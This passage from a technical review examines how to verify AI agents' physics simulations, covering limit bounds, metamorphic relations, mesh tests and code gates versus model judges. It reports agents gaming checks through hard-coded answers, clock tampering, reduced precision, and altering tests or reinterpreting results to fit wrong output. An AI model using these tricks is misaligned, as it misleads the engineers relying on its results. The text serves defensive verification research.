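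Honest solutions used methods that would still work on other inputs the task allowed, while gamed ones did not. The size of the excess did not separate the two, since an honest solution reached 201 times the bound and the gamed ones reached at most 78 times.

### Choosing how tight to make the bound

A bound can be wrong because the person or model deriving it made a mistake. For *Omokage*, two AI models proposed a bound for each calculation and criticised each other's work until they agreed. Human researchers then revised 9 of the 30 bounds. In the grid calculations, the AI models had counted each array as moving once per run, although the arrays were too large to stay on the chip between steps.

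For the simplest grid calculation, this correction made the minimum time 26 times as long. The new bound better reflects what an ordinary kernel can do, but it is also easier to beat. The honest solution ran at 12 times the speed allowed by the revised bound, which is less than half the speed allowed by the original. A loose bound lets more gaming through, while a tight bound that assumes a particular method also flags people and agents who find a better one.

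In *CANN Bench*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) calculate a more detailed lower bound on running time for Huawei's Ascend 910B2 chip. Their benchmark has 1,060 test cases covering 53 types of calculation. They divide the chip into six units that work at the same time, including one for matrix arithmetic and others that move data. For each possible way of organising the kernel, the slowest unit sets the minimum time, and the bound is the shortest of these times. Data movement is the bottleneck in 63% of the cases.

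Gao and colleagues state that no real implementation can violate this bound. If a result does violate it, they flag the result for review and name three possible causes: a bound that is not tight enough, an exploit of the measurement, or something missing from their model of the chip.

Their scoring formula is the same as in *SOL-ExecBench*, but they don't cap the score at 1. If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 80, a kernel with a reported time of 21 microseconds scores 30. At 20 microseconds the formula divides by zero, and below that the score is negative. One undetected timing exploit could therefore dominate an average, so the review has to come before the score counts.

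| Study | What the bound assumes | What happens to a result that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Hari and colleagues | 16-bit arithmetic, with reused data kept on the chip | Automatic rejection if the time is more than 10% below the bound |
| Lin and colleagues | The operations in the reference program | Review of the bound and the kernel |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | The original algorithm and number format | Inspection, then full credit if the method is general |
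| Gao and colleagues | Six units at peak speed, overlapping perfectly | A score above 1 and a review |

### What an exceeded bound can mean

When a result beats a bound, there are four main explanations, and each suggests a different test.

| Explanation | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | A kernel that works only because every distance is zero, or one that alters the clock | Run it on new inputs, with a clock that the agent cannot reach |
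| Legitimate shortcut | One transformation instead of 239 time steps | Check the mathematics, then try other inputs that the task allows |
| Lower precision | 16-bit arithmetic in a 32-bit task | Compare the answer with a more precise one, and recalculate the bound for the faster format |
| Wrong bound | The open-rotor limit applied to a ducted rotor | Derive the bound again for the design that the agent submitted |

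More than one explanation can apply. Lin and colleagues classed lower precision as an exploit, and it was the most common one they found, while Zhang, Wu and colleagues accepted it when the answers were accurate enough. They differ partly because the rules of the task differ. Even Lin and colleagues permit lower precision on some problems if the answer meets a tight tolerance.

Automatic rejection makes sense only when the bound covers every method the task permits. The Betz limit meets this condition for open rotors because it holds for any blade shape. The 1-millisecond bound meets it if every correct kernel must move all 8 gigabytes. A bound based on one algorithm may not apply to others, so someone should check how the agent reached a result that beats it.

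## Checks based on symmetry, limiting cases and repeated runs

A limit check misses any wrong result that a real device could reach. Running the program again with a different input can expose some of these errors, because physics often determines how the two answers must be related even when nobody knows the correct value of either.

A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the approach in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes how a tester runs the program once, changes the input in a known way, runs it again, and reports a failure if the two outputs don't have the required relationship. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same answer for −7 as for 7. A tester can apply the same relation to any number of inputs.

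Relations about language are unreliable because a paraphrase can change the meaning of a sentence. Terragni's group manually checked 937 violations by language models and found that only about 62% were real faults. Relations from physics are more reliable, but each holds only under certain conditions.

| Change to the input | Required change in the output | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate the duct and the incoming air by 90° | The forces on the walls rotate by 90° | Gravity is negligible or rotates too |
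| Double the load on a structure | The deflection doubles | Small deflections, elastic material |
| Set the reaction rate in a sealed tank to zero | The concentration becomes uniform | Enough time for the chemicals to mix |
| Halve the mesh spacing | The error shrinks by a known factor | A smooth solution and a reasonably fine mesh |

A reaction rate of zero is a limiting case, an extreme setting with a simple answer. Any chemical pattern that remains must come from an error in the program or its setup.

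### A cantilever beam with a hard-coded answer

A cantilever is a beam fixed at one end, like a diving board. A load F on the free end moves the tip by

δ = FL³ / (3EI)

where L is the beam's length, E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. For a 2 m steel beam with E = 200 × 10⁹ pascals and I = 10⁻⁶ m⁴, a load of 750 newtons gives a deflection of 10 mm.

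Suppose an agent has to write a program that calculates this deflection for any load and length, but the scorer tests it only on this beam. A program that always returns 10 mm would get full marks. The verifier can expose it by doubling the load, which should double the deflection, or by halving the length, which should divide the deflection by eight.

| Program | 750 N, 2 m | 1,500 N, 2 m | 750 N, 1 m | What exposes it |
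|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 mm | 20 mm | 1.25 mm | – |
| Always returns 10 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm | 10 mm | Both relations |
| Scales 10 mm with the load | 10 mm | 20 mm | 10 mm | The length relation |
| Spreads the load along the beam | 3.75 mm | 7.5 mm | 0.47 mm | The known answer |
| Uses an E ten times too high | 1 mm | 2 mm | 0.125 mm | The known answer |

The last two programs satisfy both relations because their answers are wrong by the same factor every time. Only a comparison with the known answer of 10 mm reveals the error, and a new design has no known answer to compare with.

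The verifier has to make the second run itself. An agent that reports both numbers could simply double the first.

### Refining the mesh

A mesh-convergence test checks how fast the answer settles as the cells shrink. If a method has order p, its error is roughly proportional to hᵖ, where h is the mesh spacing. Halving the spacing therefore divides the error by 2ᵖ. A tester can estimate p without knowing the correct answer by comparing the results f₁, f₂ and f₃ from three meshes, each with half the spacing of the one before:

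p = log₂[(f₁ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₃)]

Here are invented results for the same beam from two programs that should both be second-order:

| Mesh spacing | Correct program | Program with a bug |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 9.600 mm | 9.600 mm |
| 10 cm | 9.900 mm | 9.800 mm |
| 5 cm | 9.975 mm | 9.900 mm |

The correct program's answers change by 0.300 and then 0.075 mm, a ratio of 4, so p = 2. The other program's answers change by 0.200 and then 0.100 mm, a ratio of 2, so p = 1. Both approach 10 mm, and the bug would be hard to notice from either final answer alone.

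The test also shows how much error remains, so an agent cannot easily pass off a convenient answer from a coarse mesh. However, the results converge to the solution of whatever equations the program solves, so a duct modeled with frictionless walls still passes. Correct programs can also converge more slowly than expected near shock waves and sharp corners.

### Measuring a set of relations with planted faults

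Mutation testing measures how many errors a set of tests can detect. Researchers make many copies of a correct program, plant one fault in each, and run the tests on these mutants. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so the score leaves them out:

score = detected mutants ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

*A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 12 small programs, including a heat conduction solver and a neural network. Three language models wrote 292 mutants meant to break scientific properties such as conservation or the order of convergence. For example, one mutant used a first-order formula in place of a second-order one. The researchers tested each program with five types of relation, giving 60 combinations.

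| Combinations | Number | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Relation matches the type of fault | 12 | 0.275 |
| Relation does not match | 48 | 0.061 |
| All | 60 | 0.104 |

The relations detected nothing in 45 of the 60 combinations. The mean slightly understates the method's performance, because Li and colleagues list six combinations that had no relation to run. But even matched relations missed most of the faults. One mutant trained a neural network for 5 rounds instead of 1,000, and the main relation for that program was too loose to detect the change.

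Saha and Kanewala found a similarly low rate. Their relations detected 14.8% of 709 mutants in programs that sort data into categories, according to *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Results on real defects look much better. In a separate comparison, relations chosen to suit each program detected all 30 real defects. This result is hard to generalise because Li and colleagues had included only defects that they already knew a relation could detect.

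### Errors that a whole battery of relations misses

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, worked out mathematically which errors a battery of relations can detect. They studied planning problems, such as how many vans and trucks to hire at the lowest cost. A language model turns a written description into equations, and a solver finds the best plan. Each number in the description has a role, such as a limit, a requirement or a cost, and its role determines how the best plan must respond to a change:

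- Raising a budget limit must not make the best plan worse.
- If every requirement is zero, the cost must be zero.
- Making trucks extremely expensive must have the same effect as banning them.
- If vans and trucks have interchangeable roles, swapping all their numbers must leave the cost unchanged.

Li and Hai proved that a correct model passes every test in the battery, so a violation means there is an error, provided the stated roles are right. The battery raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. An older method, which flags a model if an extreme change to a limit moves the result by less than 5%, flagged 54.9% of the same models. Many of the flagged models had spare capacity, so changing the limit rightly had no effect.

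They then planted 6,947 errors of 11 types. They ran the battery both with and without a trusted statement of the problem's structure.

| Planted error | Detected with trusted statement | Detected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Limit or requirement hard-coded | 60.8% | 37.5% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% |
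| Other coefficient hard-coded | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Extra constraint that never takes effect | 0% | 0% |

The tests can't detect an error that doubles the whole objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise, such as total cost). They compare signs, orderings and ratios, which doubling doesn't change. The one test that requires a specific value requires zero, which doubling also leaves unchanged. The error is harmless for planning because the best plan stays the same.

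An extra constraint that never takes effect in the tested cases doesn't change any of their outputs, so no check based on those outputs can detect it, though testing other inputs might.

If one number is ten times too large, varying only that number still produces the expected pattern, but on a stretched scale. The swap test exchanges the numbers for vans and trucks, but the factor of ten stays with the vans, so the test can detect the error. Nearly all the detections in that row come from the swap test.

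Hard-coded numbers pass any test that only forbids a change in the wrong direction. The cantilever program that always returns 10 mm would pass a test that a heavier load must not reduce the deflection. A limiting-case test is stricter and would catch this program, because the deflection must be zero when there is no load.

Without a trusted statement, the battery never detects a missing constraint, because its list of constraints has to come from the model under test and the missing one isn't on it.

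### How far this carries over to physics

The same blind spots exist in physics, where the first is more serious. A beam program with the wrong E gets every deflection wrong but keeps their ratios right, like a planning model with all its costs doubled. Doubling the costs doesn't change which plan is best, but an engineer needs the deflection in millimetres. At least one known answer or measurement is needed to set the scale.

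A constraint that never takes effect is like faulty code that runs only in certain conditions, such as when steel bends permanently. Tests with small loads would never run that code.

The guarantee against false alarms is harder to transfer. Li and Hai's relations follow from theorems about linear optimisation, and they note that nonlinear problems need their own relations. In physics, a plausible relation may be false. For example, the drag on a smooth ball can fall as its speed rises, because the air near its surface becomes turbulent. A test that required drag to increase with speed would flag a correct simulation.

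Even a true symmetry may hold only approximately in a correct program. Li and colleagues give the example of neutrons moving through a reactor. The equations have rotational symmetry, but a common type of solver follows the neutrons along a fixed set of directions, so it reproduces the symmetry only for rotations by certain angles. The check therefore needs a tolerance, which brings back the tradeoff between false alarms and misses.

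Two of their other examples show both sides of this tradeoff. In one, a properly trained neural network gave 0.0005 at a boundary where the exact answer was zero. A tolerance of 0.0001 flagged this result, while 0.001 accepted it but would also accept a real fault of the same size. In the other, a real bug in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, made its random number generator set the last binary digit of every number to zero. The numbers still had the right average, range and distribution, so the faulty version passed.

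### Who writes the relations

According to *NOETHER*, finding good relations is the main bottleneck in this kind of testing because it takes detailed knowledge of both the program and its subject. *NOETHER* derives relations mechanically from the mathematical structure of the equations, such as their symmetries, but experts still have to describe that structure. The method also misses some known relations. For example, it could not derive a relation for how the effect of inserting two groups of control rods together in a nuclear reactor differs from the sum of their separate effects.

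Language models can write the relations, but their mistakes cause false alarms. When a model assigned the roles in Li and Hai's planning problems, the battery flagged 155 solutions whose final value was correct. About 77% of these flags came from errors in the assigned roles. The other 23% exposed real defects that did not change the final value.

*FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models write tests for structural simulation code. A test succeeds only if it accepts a correct program and rejects every known wrong one. In one task, the wrong program swaps the values for a beam's resistance to bending in two directions. A test on a beam with equal resistance in both directions would accept this program, so the model must choose unequal values. The best model, GPT-5, scored 73.8% across 33 tasks. None of the ten models wrote a successful test for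 the full buckling analysis, which calculates the load at which a structure suddenly gives way.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 17 harder tasks.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |

Fable was the best of 15 models at writing the programs but much weaker at testing them. In both benchmarks, the models were told what each test should cover, so the scores don't show whether a model would think of the right relation itself.

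Hamdi and colleagues also studied agents that chose their own tests. They used language models to classify what had gone wrong with the testing in 249 runs where the agent submitted a wrong program. In 73.1% of these runs, the agent tested too few situations, and in 70.3% it relied on general consistency checks. For example, GLM-5.2 confirmed that its equations were symmetric and handled rigid motion correctly, but its program failed on a distorted mesh. In 28.5%, the test and the program shared an error, so they agreed. In 12.0%, the agent changed the test or reinterpreted its result to fit the wrong output, which could be gaming or confusion.

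These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often such tests work. In one successful run, Fable wrote a program for rubber-like materials and Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched a known solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move every interior point equally, but an interior point landed in the wrong place. Fable traced the error to an incorrect derivative, and the corrected program passed the benchmark's independent evaluation.

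### The cost of extra runs

Li and Hai's battery needs about 25 solver runs per model, which take 0.014 seconds in total. Twenty-five runs of an eight-hour flow simulation would take 200 hours of computing. Stopping early may not save much, since on a set of larger planning problems the full battery took about 105 runs and reaching 95% of its detection rate took 88.

A verifier can do mesh tests with less compute by making the mesh coarser instead of finer. Doubling the spacing in three dimensions leaves an eighth of the cells. If compute is proportional to the number of cells, two coarser runs, each doubling the previous spacing, add about 14% to the compute used by the original run, while one run at half the original spacing takes eight times as much as the original. The coarse meshes must be fine enough that the error shrinks at a regular rate as the spacing decreases.

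Some checks, such as the equation check by Song and colleagues, need no extra runs. The equation check works before the solver starts and can expose a missing term that every repeated run would also omit. A verifier could apply it to every submission and save repeated runs for designs that someone intends to build.

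## Who accepts the result: fixed rules or the model

The people running the agent can use a check's residual as a gate to decide whether a finished result counts. They can also give it to the agent as feedback for repairing what failed, or as a score for comparing attempts and searching for a better one.

| Use | What the agent learns | Example for a duct that loses 3% of its air |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Whether the result passed | The verifier rejects the design |
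| Feedback | Which check failed, and by how much | The agent finds a mistyped outlet condition and corrects it |
| Score | How one attempt compares with another | The agent keeps whichever of ten runs has the smallest residual |

More attempts at a check make it more likely that an agent will pass with a wrong result. Suppose a mass balance accepts 10% of wrong results. An agent that can submit eight different wrong results, stopping at the first pass, has a 57% chance of getting one accepted, assuming the attempts are independent. But feedback helps an honest agent fix the real fault, so extra attempts are often worth allowing. One compromise is to use some checks for feedback and keep others for deciding whether to accept the result.

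### How CFD Forge reaches a verdict

In CFD Forge, a language model makes proposals and fixed checks determine whether a result is accepted. Oza and colleagues write a contract for each family of flows before any run. It sets the physical model, the type of each boundary, the permitted range of cases and the limits that a result must meet. The two families are flow through a nozzle that narrows and then widens, and flow through a channel in which supersonic air hits a step.

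The model interprets the request, reads the measurements and writes a summary, but code constrains it along the way:

1. The model leaves blank whatever the request doesn't specify. Code fills the blanks with defaults and refuses requests outside the permitted range.
2. After the simulation, code compares the measurements with the limits.
3. The model suggests a diagnosis and proposes one action from a closed list, such as accepting the result, running for longer or refining the mesh.
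4. Code approves or refuses the action. For example, it refuses to refine the mesh of an unhealthy solution.
5. Separate code gives the verdict. If a correction is due, the cycle repeats, up to four times in all.

One request for air at Mach 2 (twice the speed of sound) took 165 seconds from start to finish. The model's summary attached seconds, pascals and kelvins to scaled quantities that have no units, and included a sentence about nozzle theory, which did not apply. Oza and colleagues do not count the summary as evidence.

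The main limits are as follows:

| What code checks | Nozzle | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Mass balance | Inflow and outflow differ by less than 0.1% | Residual below 10⁻⁶ of the flow, counting stored mass |
| Steadiness | Monitored values and flow fields change by less than 0.2% | Not required |
| Expected flow | Mach 0.9–1.1 in the throat, above 1.05 at the outlet | Supersonic inflow, with pressure, density and temperature rising across the shock |
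| Agreement with theory | Exit pressure within 5%, other quantities within 3% | Not required |

Code removes the theoretical values from the evidence before the model sees it, so the model cannot steer a nozzle run towards the expected exit pressure. The model does see the result of the check on whether the flow has settled, so it can use that check as feedback, and the run must also pass it to be accepted.

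The contract also prevents some of the easiest ways to game a simulation, because the model cannot choose a more convenient type of wall. In an earlier prototype that gave the model more freedom, the model was asked for a nozzle flow without viscosity but chose a viscous one, and the run ended with a mass-flow imbalance of 50.8%. However, the contract covers only a narrow range of flows, and each new kind needs its own contract.

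The code can return four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Recorded example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Every check passes, and the request doesn't depend on a missing limit | The Mach 2 step |
| Correct and rerun | The run is healthy but unfinished, and a permitted correction remains | The nozzle after 1 millisecond |
| Reject | The run breaks a limit for another reason, or no permitted correction remains | A taller step at Mach 3, where code could find no shock front to measure |
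| Inconclusive | The evidence or a necessary limit is missing | A request to test whether the mesh affects the answer |

In the inconclusive case, the model refined the mesh from 4,032 to 16,128 cells. Both solutions passed their checks, so the model proposed accepting the result. The code rejected the proposal because nobody had set a limit on how much the answer could change between meshes. Across 19 recorded sessions, the code approved 25 of the model's 28 recorded proposals and rejected the other three.

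A gate is most convincing when its limits are set before the results are known. Oza and colleagues set the nozzle limits before the first session and did not allow themselves to relax them to pass a run. Their rejection of the turbulent cube is less convincing because they chose the limit of 1.25 after they had the data, although the measured growth of 2.10 was far above it.

### What happened when the model decided alone

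To test the division of labour, Oza and colleagues replayed 36 recorded simulation states through four controllers. Sixteen states were unaltered. Another 18 were copies of an accepted Mach 2 run with one diagnostic changed, for example to show that the solver had not finished or that air was flowing through a solid wall. The last two reproduced errors in the checks that had made healthy runs appear to fail.

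Three of the controllers used the same small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It judged each planted fault three times and every other state five times.

| Controller | Correct on unaltered states | Planted faults accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no model | 16 of 16 | 0 of 18 |
| CFD Forge: model proposes, code decides | 79 of 79 | 0 of 53 |
| Model decides, with the check results | 74 of 79 | 0 of 53 |
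| Model decides, without the check results | 72 of 79 | 50 of 53 |

(A few model calls failed, so some totals are one short.)

When the model did not receive the check results, it could still see 13 of the 18 altered diagnostics. It accepted 12 of those 13 faults in all three repeats, usually because the run had reached its target time, and stopped only at an explicit fatal-error flag. The other five alterations were in data it did not receive, so accepting them was not a failure of judgement. The model also made seven errors on unaltered states, all by accepting states it should not have accepted.

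The perfect scores of the fixed rule and CFD Forge are less impressive than they look, because both end with the same code, and Oza and colleagues used that code's verdict as the right answer for unaltered states. The comparison measures how well a model agrees with the checks, not whether the checks are right.

It also doesn't show that taking the decision away from the model prevented any wrong acceptance. When the model had the check results, it never proposed accepting a state that had failed a check. Giving it the results may have been enough to prevent wrong acceptances, though the instructions and answer format also differed between the setups. Enforcement would matter for a model that tried to justify accepting a state despite a failed check.

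None of the controllers faced an agent that was trying to cheat. The planted faults came from one family of flows, and each was a changed number in a record that the checks read directly. A fault in the simulation itself might never reach that record. A stronger model might also do better alone.

Even so, the results give little reason to use a model where a threshold can decide. Model judgments are also less repeatable. Oza and colleagues gave the model identical evidence about the turbulent cube three times. Two of the outputs described the flow as still developing, and the third reported a numerical instability, although the solver was working properly.

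### Models that judge images and input files

A fixed rule covers only the faults that someone anticipated. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to inspect pictures of the simulated flow. The model compares the pictures with the request and returns one of three verdicts: proceed, revise or rerun.

A vision-language model caught a real error in a study of air flowing over a downward step. The air separates from the wall at the step and reattaches further downstream. The program that measured the reattachment distance gave negative values, and the value was identical for three of the four turbulence models. After the vision-language model flagged this, the system did not rank the turbulence models. A rule that the distance must be positive would also have caught the error, but no one had written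 one.

Somasekharan and colleagues then planted four types of fault in each of four finished simulations:

| Planted fault | Flagged |
|---|---|
| A requested output is missing | 4 of 4 |
| The result contradicts the size that the request specifies | 4 of 4 |
| Output files contain zeros or other meaningless values | 4 of 4 |
| The run stopped before the flow settled | 2 of 4 |
| No fault | 4 of 4 |

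The last row weakens the results in the others, because the model flagged 18 of the 20 cases, including every sound one. A program that flagged everything would have caught all 16 faults. Somasekharan and colleagues attribute the false alarms to requests that mentioned outputs missing from the test's limited set of pictures, and they don't expect this problem in normal use. They may be right, but this test doesn't show that the model can tell sound runs from faulty ones.

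The two faulty runs that it missed looked complete because the input file gave the shortened time as the planned end. CFD Forge's steadiness limits are meant to catch this kind of fault, and Somasekharan and colleagues recommend running a similar fixed test before the model looks at the pictures.

Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a critic of input files for GEOS, an open-source program that simulates flow and deformation in rock. Their system uses GEOS to simulate underground carbon dioxide storage. They prepared 12 pairs of files. In each pair, one file was valid and the other contradicted an explicit requirement that their fixed checks did not cover. The critic found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the valid files and sent the other 11 to human review. Taverniers and colleagues had decided beforehand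 that the critic must approve at least 11 valid files, so they left it out of their main evaluation.

| Model as judge | Faulty cases accepted | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Oza and colleagues, without check results | 50 of 53 | None of the unaltered states |
| Somasekharan and colleagues | 2 of 16 | 4 of 4 |
| Taverniers and colleagues | 0 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The table cannot be used to rank the models, because their tasks and instructions also differed. But one model accepted almost everything and the other two flagged almost everything, so an engineer would have to measure how often such a judge accepts bad results and how often it flags good ones before relying on it. The critic could still be useful as a source of questions for a human reviewer, since it found faults that the fixed checks did not cover.

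### Fixed tests on finished runs

AutoMOOSE, whose mass and energy checks came up earlier, also simulates how the crystals in a metal, called grains, merge into fewer and larger ones. An agent called the Skeptic applies fixed tests to each finished run. The run must reach its planned end and start with the requested number of grains, and that number must never rise. The grain count N must also follow a known scaling law,

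1/N − 1/N₀ = kt

where N₀ is the initial count, t is time and k is a positive constant. If 20 grains become 10 after 1,000 nanoseconds, about 5 should remain after 3,000. The Skeptic accepts a run if a straight line fits 1/N with an R² of at least 0.90. For a series of runs at different temperatures, k must also rise with temperature according to a standard formula.

*AutoMOOSE* reports a benchmark of 25 tasks. All 25 input files were valid, 19 runs finished, and 15 passed every test. The same 15 also met the benchmark's own criteria, but those criteria include the same R² test, so the agreement is weak support.

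The ten failures are little help in judging the value of the physics tests. Six runs did not finish, which the solver's log would show anyway. The other four may have been sound, since they behaved as expected apart from an R² slightly below 0.90. In a separate comparison, simulations that people had set up would have failed too, with R² values of only 0.750 at 450 kelvin and 0.804 at 600 kelvin. Those runs started with just 15 grains, so each disappearing grain causes a visible jump, and even a correct run may not follow a smooth line.

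The benchmark contained no planted faults, so it does not measure how many wrong results the Skeptic would accept. Taverniers and colleagues planted seven defects, one at a time, in a valid GEOS input file and switched off the checks that normally run before the solver. GEOS itself rejected four of them at startup. The other three ran, and the physics gate caught only one of them, a porosity of 1.8, which would mean the rock contained more empty space than its own volume.

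In one of the two misses, the solid rock had a negative density, which the gate didn't catch because its density check covered only the fluid. In the full system, an input check rejects this value before the run. In the other miss, the sealing layer above the reservoir was as permeable as the reservoir. Rock can have that permeability, so finding the error requires comparing it with the request.

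When Taverniers and colleagues fed altered numbers directly to the same check functions, the functions caught all 15 violations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered numbers. This contrast is a good reason to be cautious about CFD Forge's planted faults, which were also altered numbers.

An error during development showed why the system needs to compare each run with the request. The request was to inject carbon dioxide at 2 kg per second for 1,460 days, then stop and watch until day 3,650. The model wrote files that injected 5 or 10 kg per second and did not stop on time. The mass balance still closed, because stored mass rose by exactly the amount injected. Injecting 10 kg per second for all 3,650 days would have stored 12.5 times the mass requested.

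The system now requires the stored mass to be within 1% of the requested amount when injection stops. It accepts a run only if the run finishes, every applicable physics check passes and the result matches the request. Missing data also blocks acceptance, so an agent cannot pass by leaving out a file that a check needs.

Fixed code can also prevent errors by doing part of the setup. In tests on two flow problems, giving the model documentation and examples raised the number of valid input files from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20, but none of those runs passed the full set of checks. When code also corrected the files and calculated the starting pressures and well settings, all 20 passed. Taverniers and colleagues had developed the code with these two problems in mind, so the success rate on new problems could be lower.

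### Feedback for repair

Feedback can lead a model to remove the symptom instead of the fault. While building their system, Taverniers and colleagues had a model rewrite a whole input file to get rid of warnings about scheduled events. The new file no longer produced the warnings, but it had lost the event that drives the solver, so GEOS exited without simulating anything. This was probably an honest mistake, but a check that looked only for warnings would have rewarded it.

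The researchers responded by limiting what a repair to an existing file can change. The model must name the setting or table it will edit, and code checks that required content remains intact. In a test with three planted defects, one edit per defect was enough, and all three simulations then passed. The system left two valid files unchanged. The researchers chose defects that their repair procedure was built to handle, so the test doesn't show how often it would fix other kinds of defects.

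AutoMOOSE gives its repair program even less freedom. Each failed test is matched to a likely cause and a fixed type of correction, such as a shorter time step, a finer mesh or a longer run. The program gets at most three attempts, and the corrected run must pass all the tests again. Lengthening the run is the riskiest correction, because if the program stops as soon as R² reaches 0.90, it may be selecting a favourable stretch of data.

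A repair loop must also prevent changes to the task. AI CFD Scientist forbids its agents to replace the experiment or relax the success criteria to make a failing case easier. CFD Forge likewise applies the original limits after every correction.

### Whether a higher score means better physics

*Execution-Grounded Agents* uses check results as a reward while a model is solving a task, without retraining it. The model writes several candidate programs. A fixed scientific test program runs them and reports crashes, numerical errors beyond a tolerance, and violated invariants. The search then continues from the candidate with the most informative report. On 50 scientific coding tasks, this raised the pass rate of Llama-3.1-70b, an older open-weight model, from 58% to 84%.

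The same oracles provided the feedback and determined the pass rate, so some of the 13 additional passes could be programs that satisfy the tests without being correct. The numerical comparisons make this less likely than with invariants alone, since a program that conserves mass but gives the wrong answer should fail them. But a program can still match the expected numbers on the tested inputs and fail on others, like the beam program that always returned 10 mm. Measuring how much of the gain is real would require running the 42 programs on new inputs, with checks the search never used.

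AI CFD Scientist shows how narrow a gain from this kind of search can be. It tried 44 changes to a standard turbulence model to better match the wall friction in a highly detailed simulation of flow over a hill. The best change reduced the error by 7.89%. It strengthens or weakens the simulated turbulence in four patches at fixed positions, one centred almost exactly where the original error was worst. Somasekharan and colleagues call it a candidate model and have not tested it on other shapes. Those patches could easily be in the wrong places on a different hill.

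The nozzle example in CFD Forge shows that a sensible pass/fail check can make a bad score. The exit pressure was 1.83% below the theoretical value on the coarsest mesh (2,112 cells) and 3.16% below it on the finest (13,200 cells). The theory treats the flow as one-dimensional, so a more accurate simulation can differ more from it. Both results pass the 5% limit, but an agent rewarded for matching the theory would choose the coarsest mesh.

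## Honest work that fails the checks

Even a correct simulation rarely satisfies a physical law exactly, so an invariant check will sometimes flag honest work. The cause may be the numerical method, something the check leaves out, or a bug in the check's code.

### Errors that shrink with the mesh and time step

Dividing space into cells and time into steps usually leaves much larger errors than the tiny residuals left by rounding. Taverniers and colleagues measured these discretization errors on a problem with a known solution, in which a load squeezes fluid out of a porous column.

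| Cells | Longest time step | Pressure error | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25 s | 1.05% | 3.32% |
| 80 | 0.25 s | 0.99% | 3.09% |
| 80 | 0.0625 s | 0.33% | 1.07% |

All three runs solve the right equations, but a 2% tolerance on displacement would flag two of them and a 1% tolerance would flag all three. Doubling the number of cells barely reduced the error, while cutting the time step to a quarter removed about two thirds of it.

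A checker can allow for this by using the method's order of accuracy, p. As with mesh spacing, the error at time step Δt is roughly CΔtᵖ. One trusted run is enough to estimate C, and the tolerance can then be

τ = s × CΔtᵖ

where s is a safety factor. Suppose the energy in a second-order simulation should stay constant but fluctuates by 0.4% in a trusted run with a time step of 4 femtoseconds (fs). With s = 2, the tolerances are:

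| Time step | Expected fluctuation | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 fs | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 fs | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 fs | 0.025% | 0.05% |

A fixed tolerance of 0.2% would flag the honest run at 4 fs, but at 1 fs it would accept a fluctuation eight times as large as the method should produce.

Merz and Shirts (2018), in *Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations*, avoid estimating C by running the same molecular simulation with two time steps and comparing the energy fluctuations. For the second-order methods common in this field, halving the step should divide the fluctuation by four. They tested this on 1,000 argon atoms with three ways of ignoring the forces between distant atoms. When the force faded out smoothly, the fluctuations shrank as expected at every step size down to an eighth of a femtosecond. When the force and the energy both stopped abruptly at a set distance, the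 fluctuations hardly depended on the time step, which exposed the flaw in the abrupt cutoff.

How much the error should shrink when the time step is halved depends on the method. In *Picosecond to microsecond dynamics of X-ray irradiated materials*, a simulation of heated material conserves energy only approximately, with an error proportional to the time step. Halving the step therefore halves the error, and a check that requires a fourfold reduction would wrongly flag the simulation. A much shorter step was also impractical, since simulating one microsecond already took about 11 days on one processor core.

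No single percentage limit suits every solver and balance. In CFD Forge's accepted nozzle run, inflow and outflow differed by 0.055%. Oza and colleagues' limit of 10⁻⁶ for the supersonic step would reject that run, because the difference is 550 times too large. They can set such a tight limit because the step's accounting includes stored mass and balances to within rounding error. The nozzle's 0.1% limit would be too loose for the step, where it would accept a residual nearly 20 million times the largest one in the healthy run.

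### Tolerances from reference runs

A complicated model may have no simple formula for predicting the normal residual. A checker can instead measure the residual on trusted runs and use the largest value as the tolerance. If the next honest run is similar to the n reference runs, the chance that its residual exceeds all of theirs is 1/(n + 1). The false-alarm rate is therefore about 5% with 20 reference runs and 0.5% with 199.

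Climate modellers use a more elaborate version of this idea. A new compiler or computer changes the last digits of a simulation, and chaos magnifies the difference until the outputs no longer match. Scientists used to decide whether such a change was harmless by comparing simulations that typically covered 400 years. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, describe a faster procedure:

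1. Run the trusted version many times for nine time steps, making a tiny change to the starting temperatures each time.
2. Average each output over the whole globe, and find the main patterns in which the outputs vary together.
3. Run the new version three times and compare its patterns with the trusted spread.
4. Flag the new version if at least three patterns fall outside the limit in two or more of the three runs.

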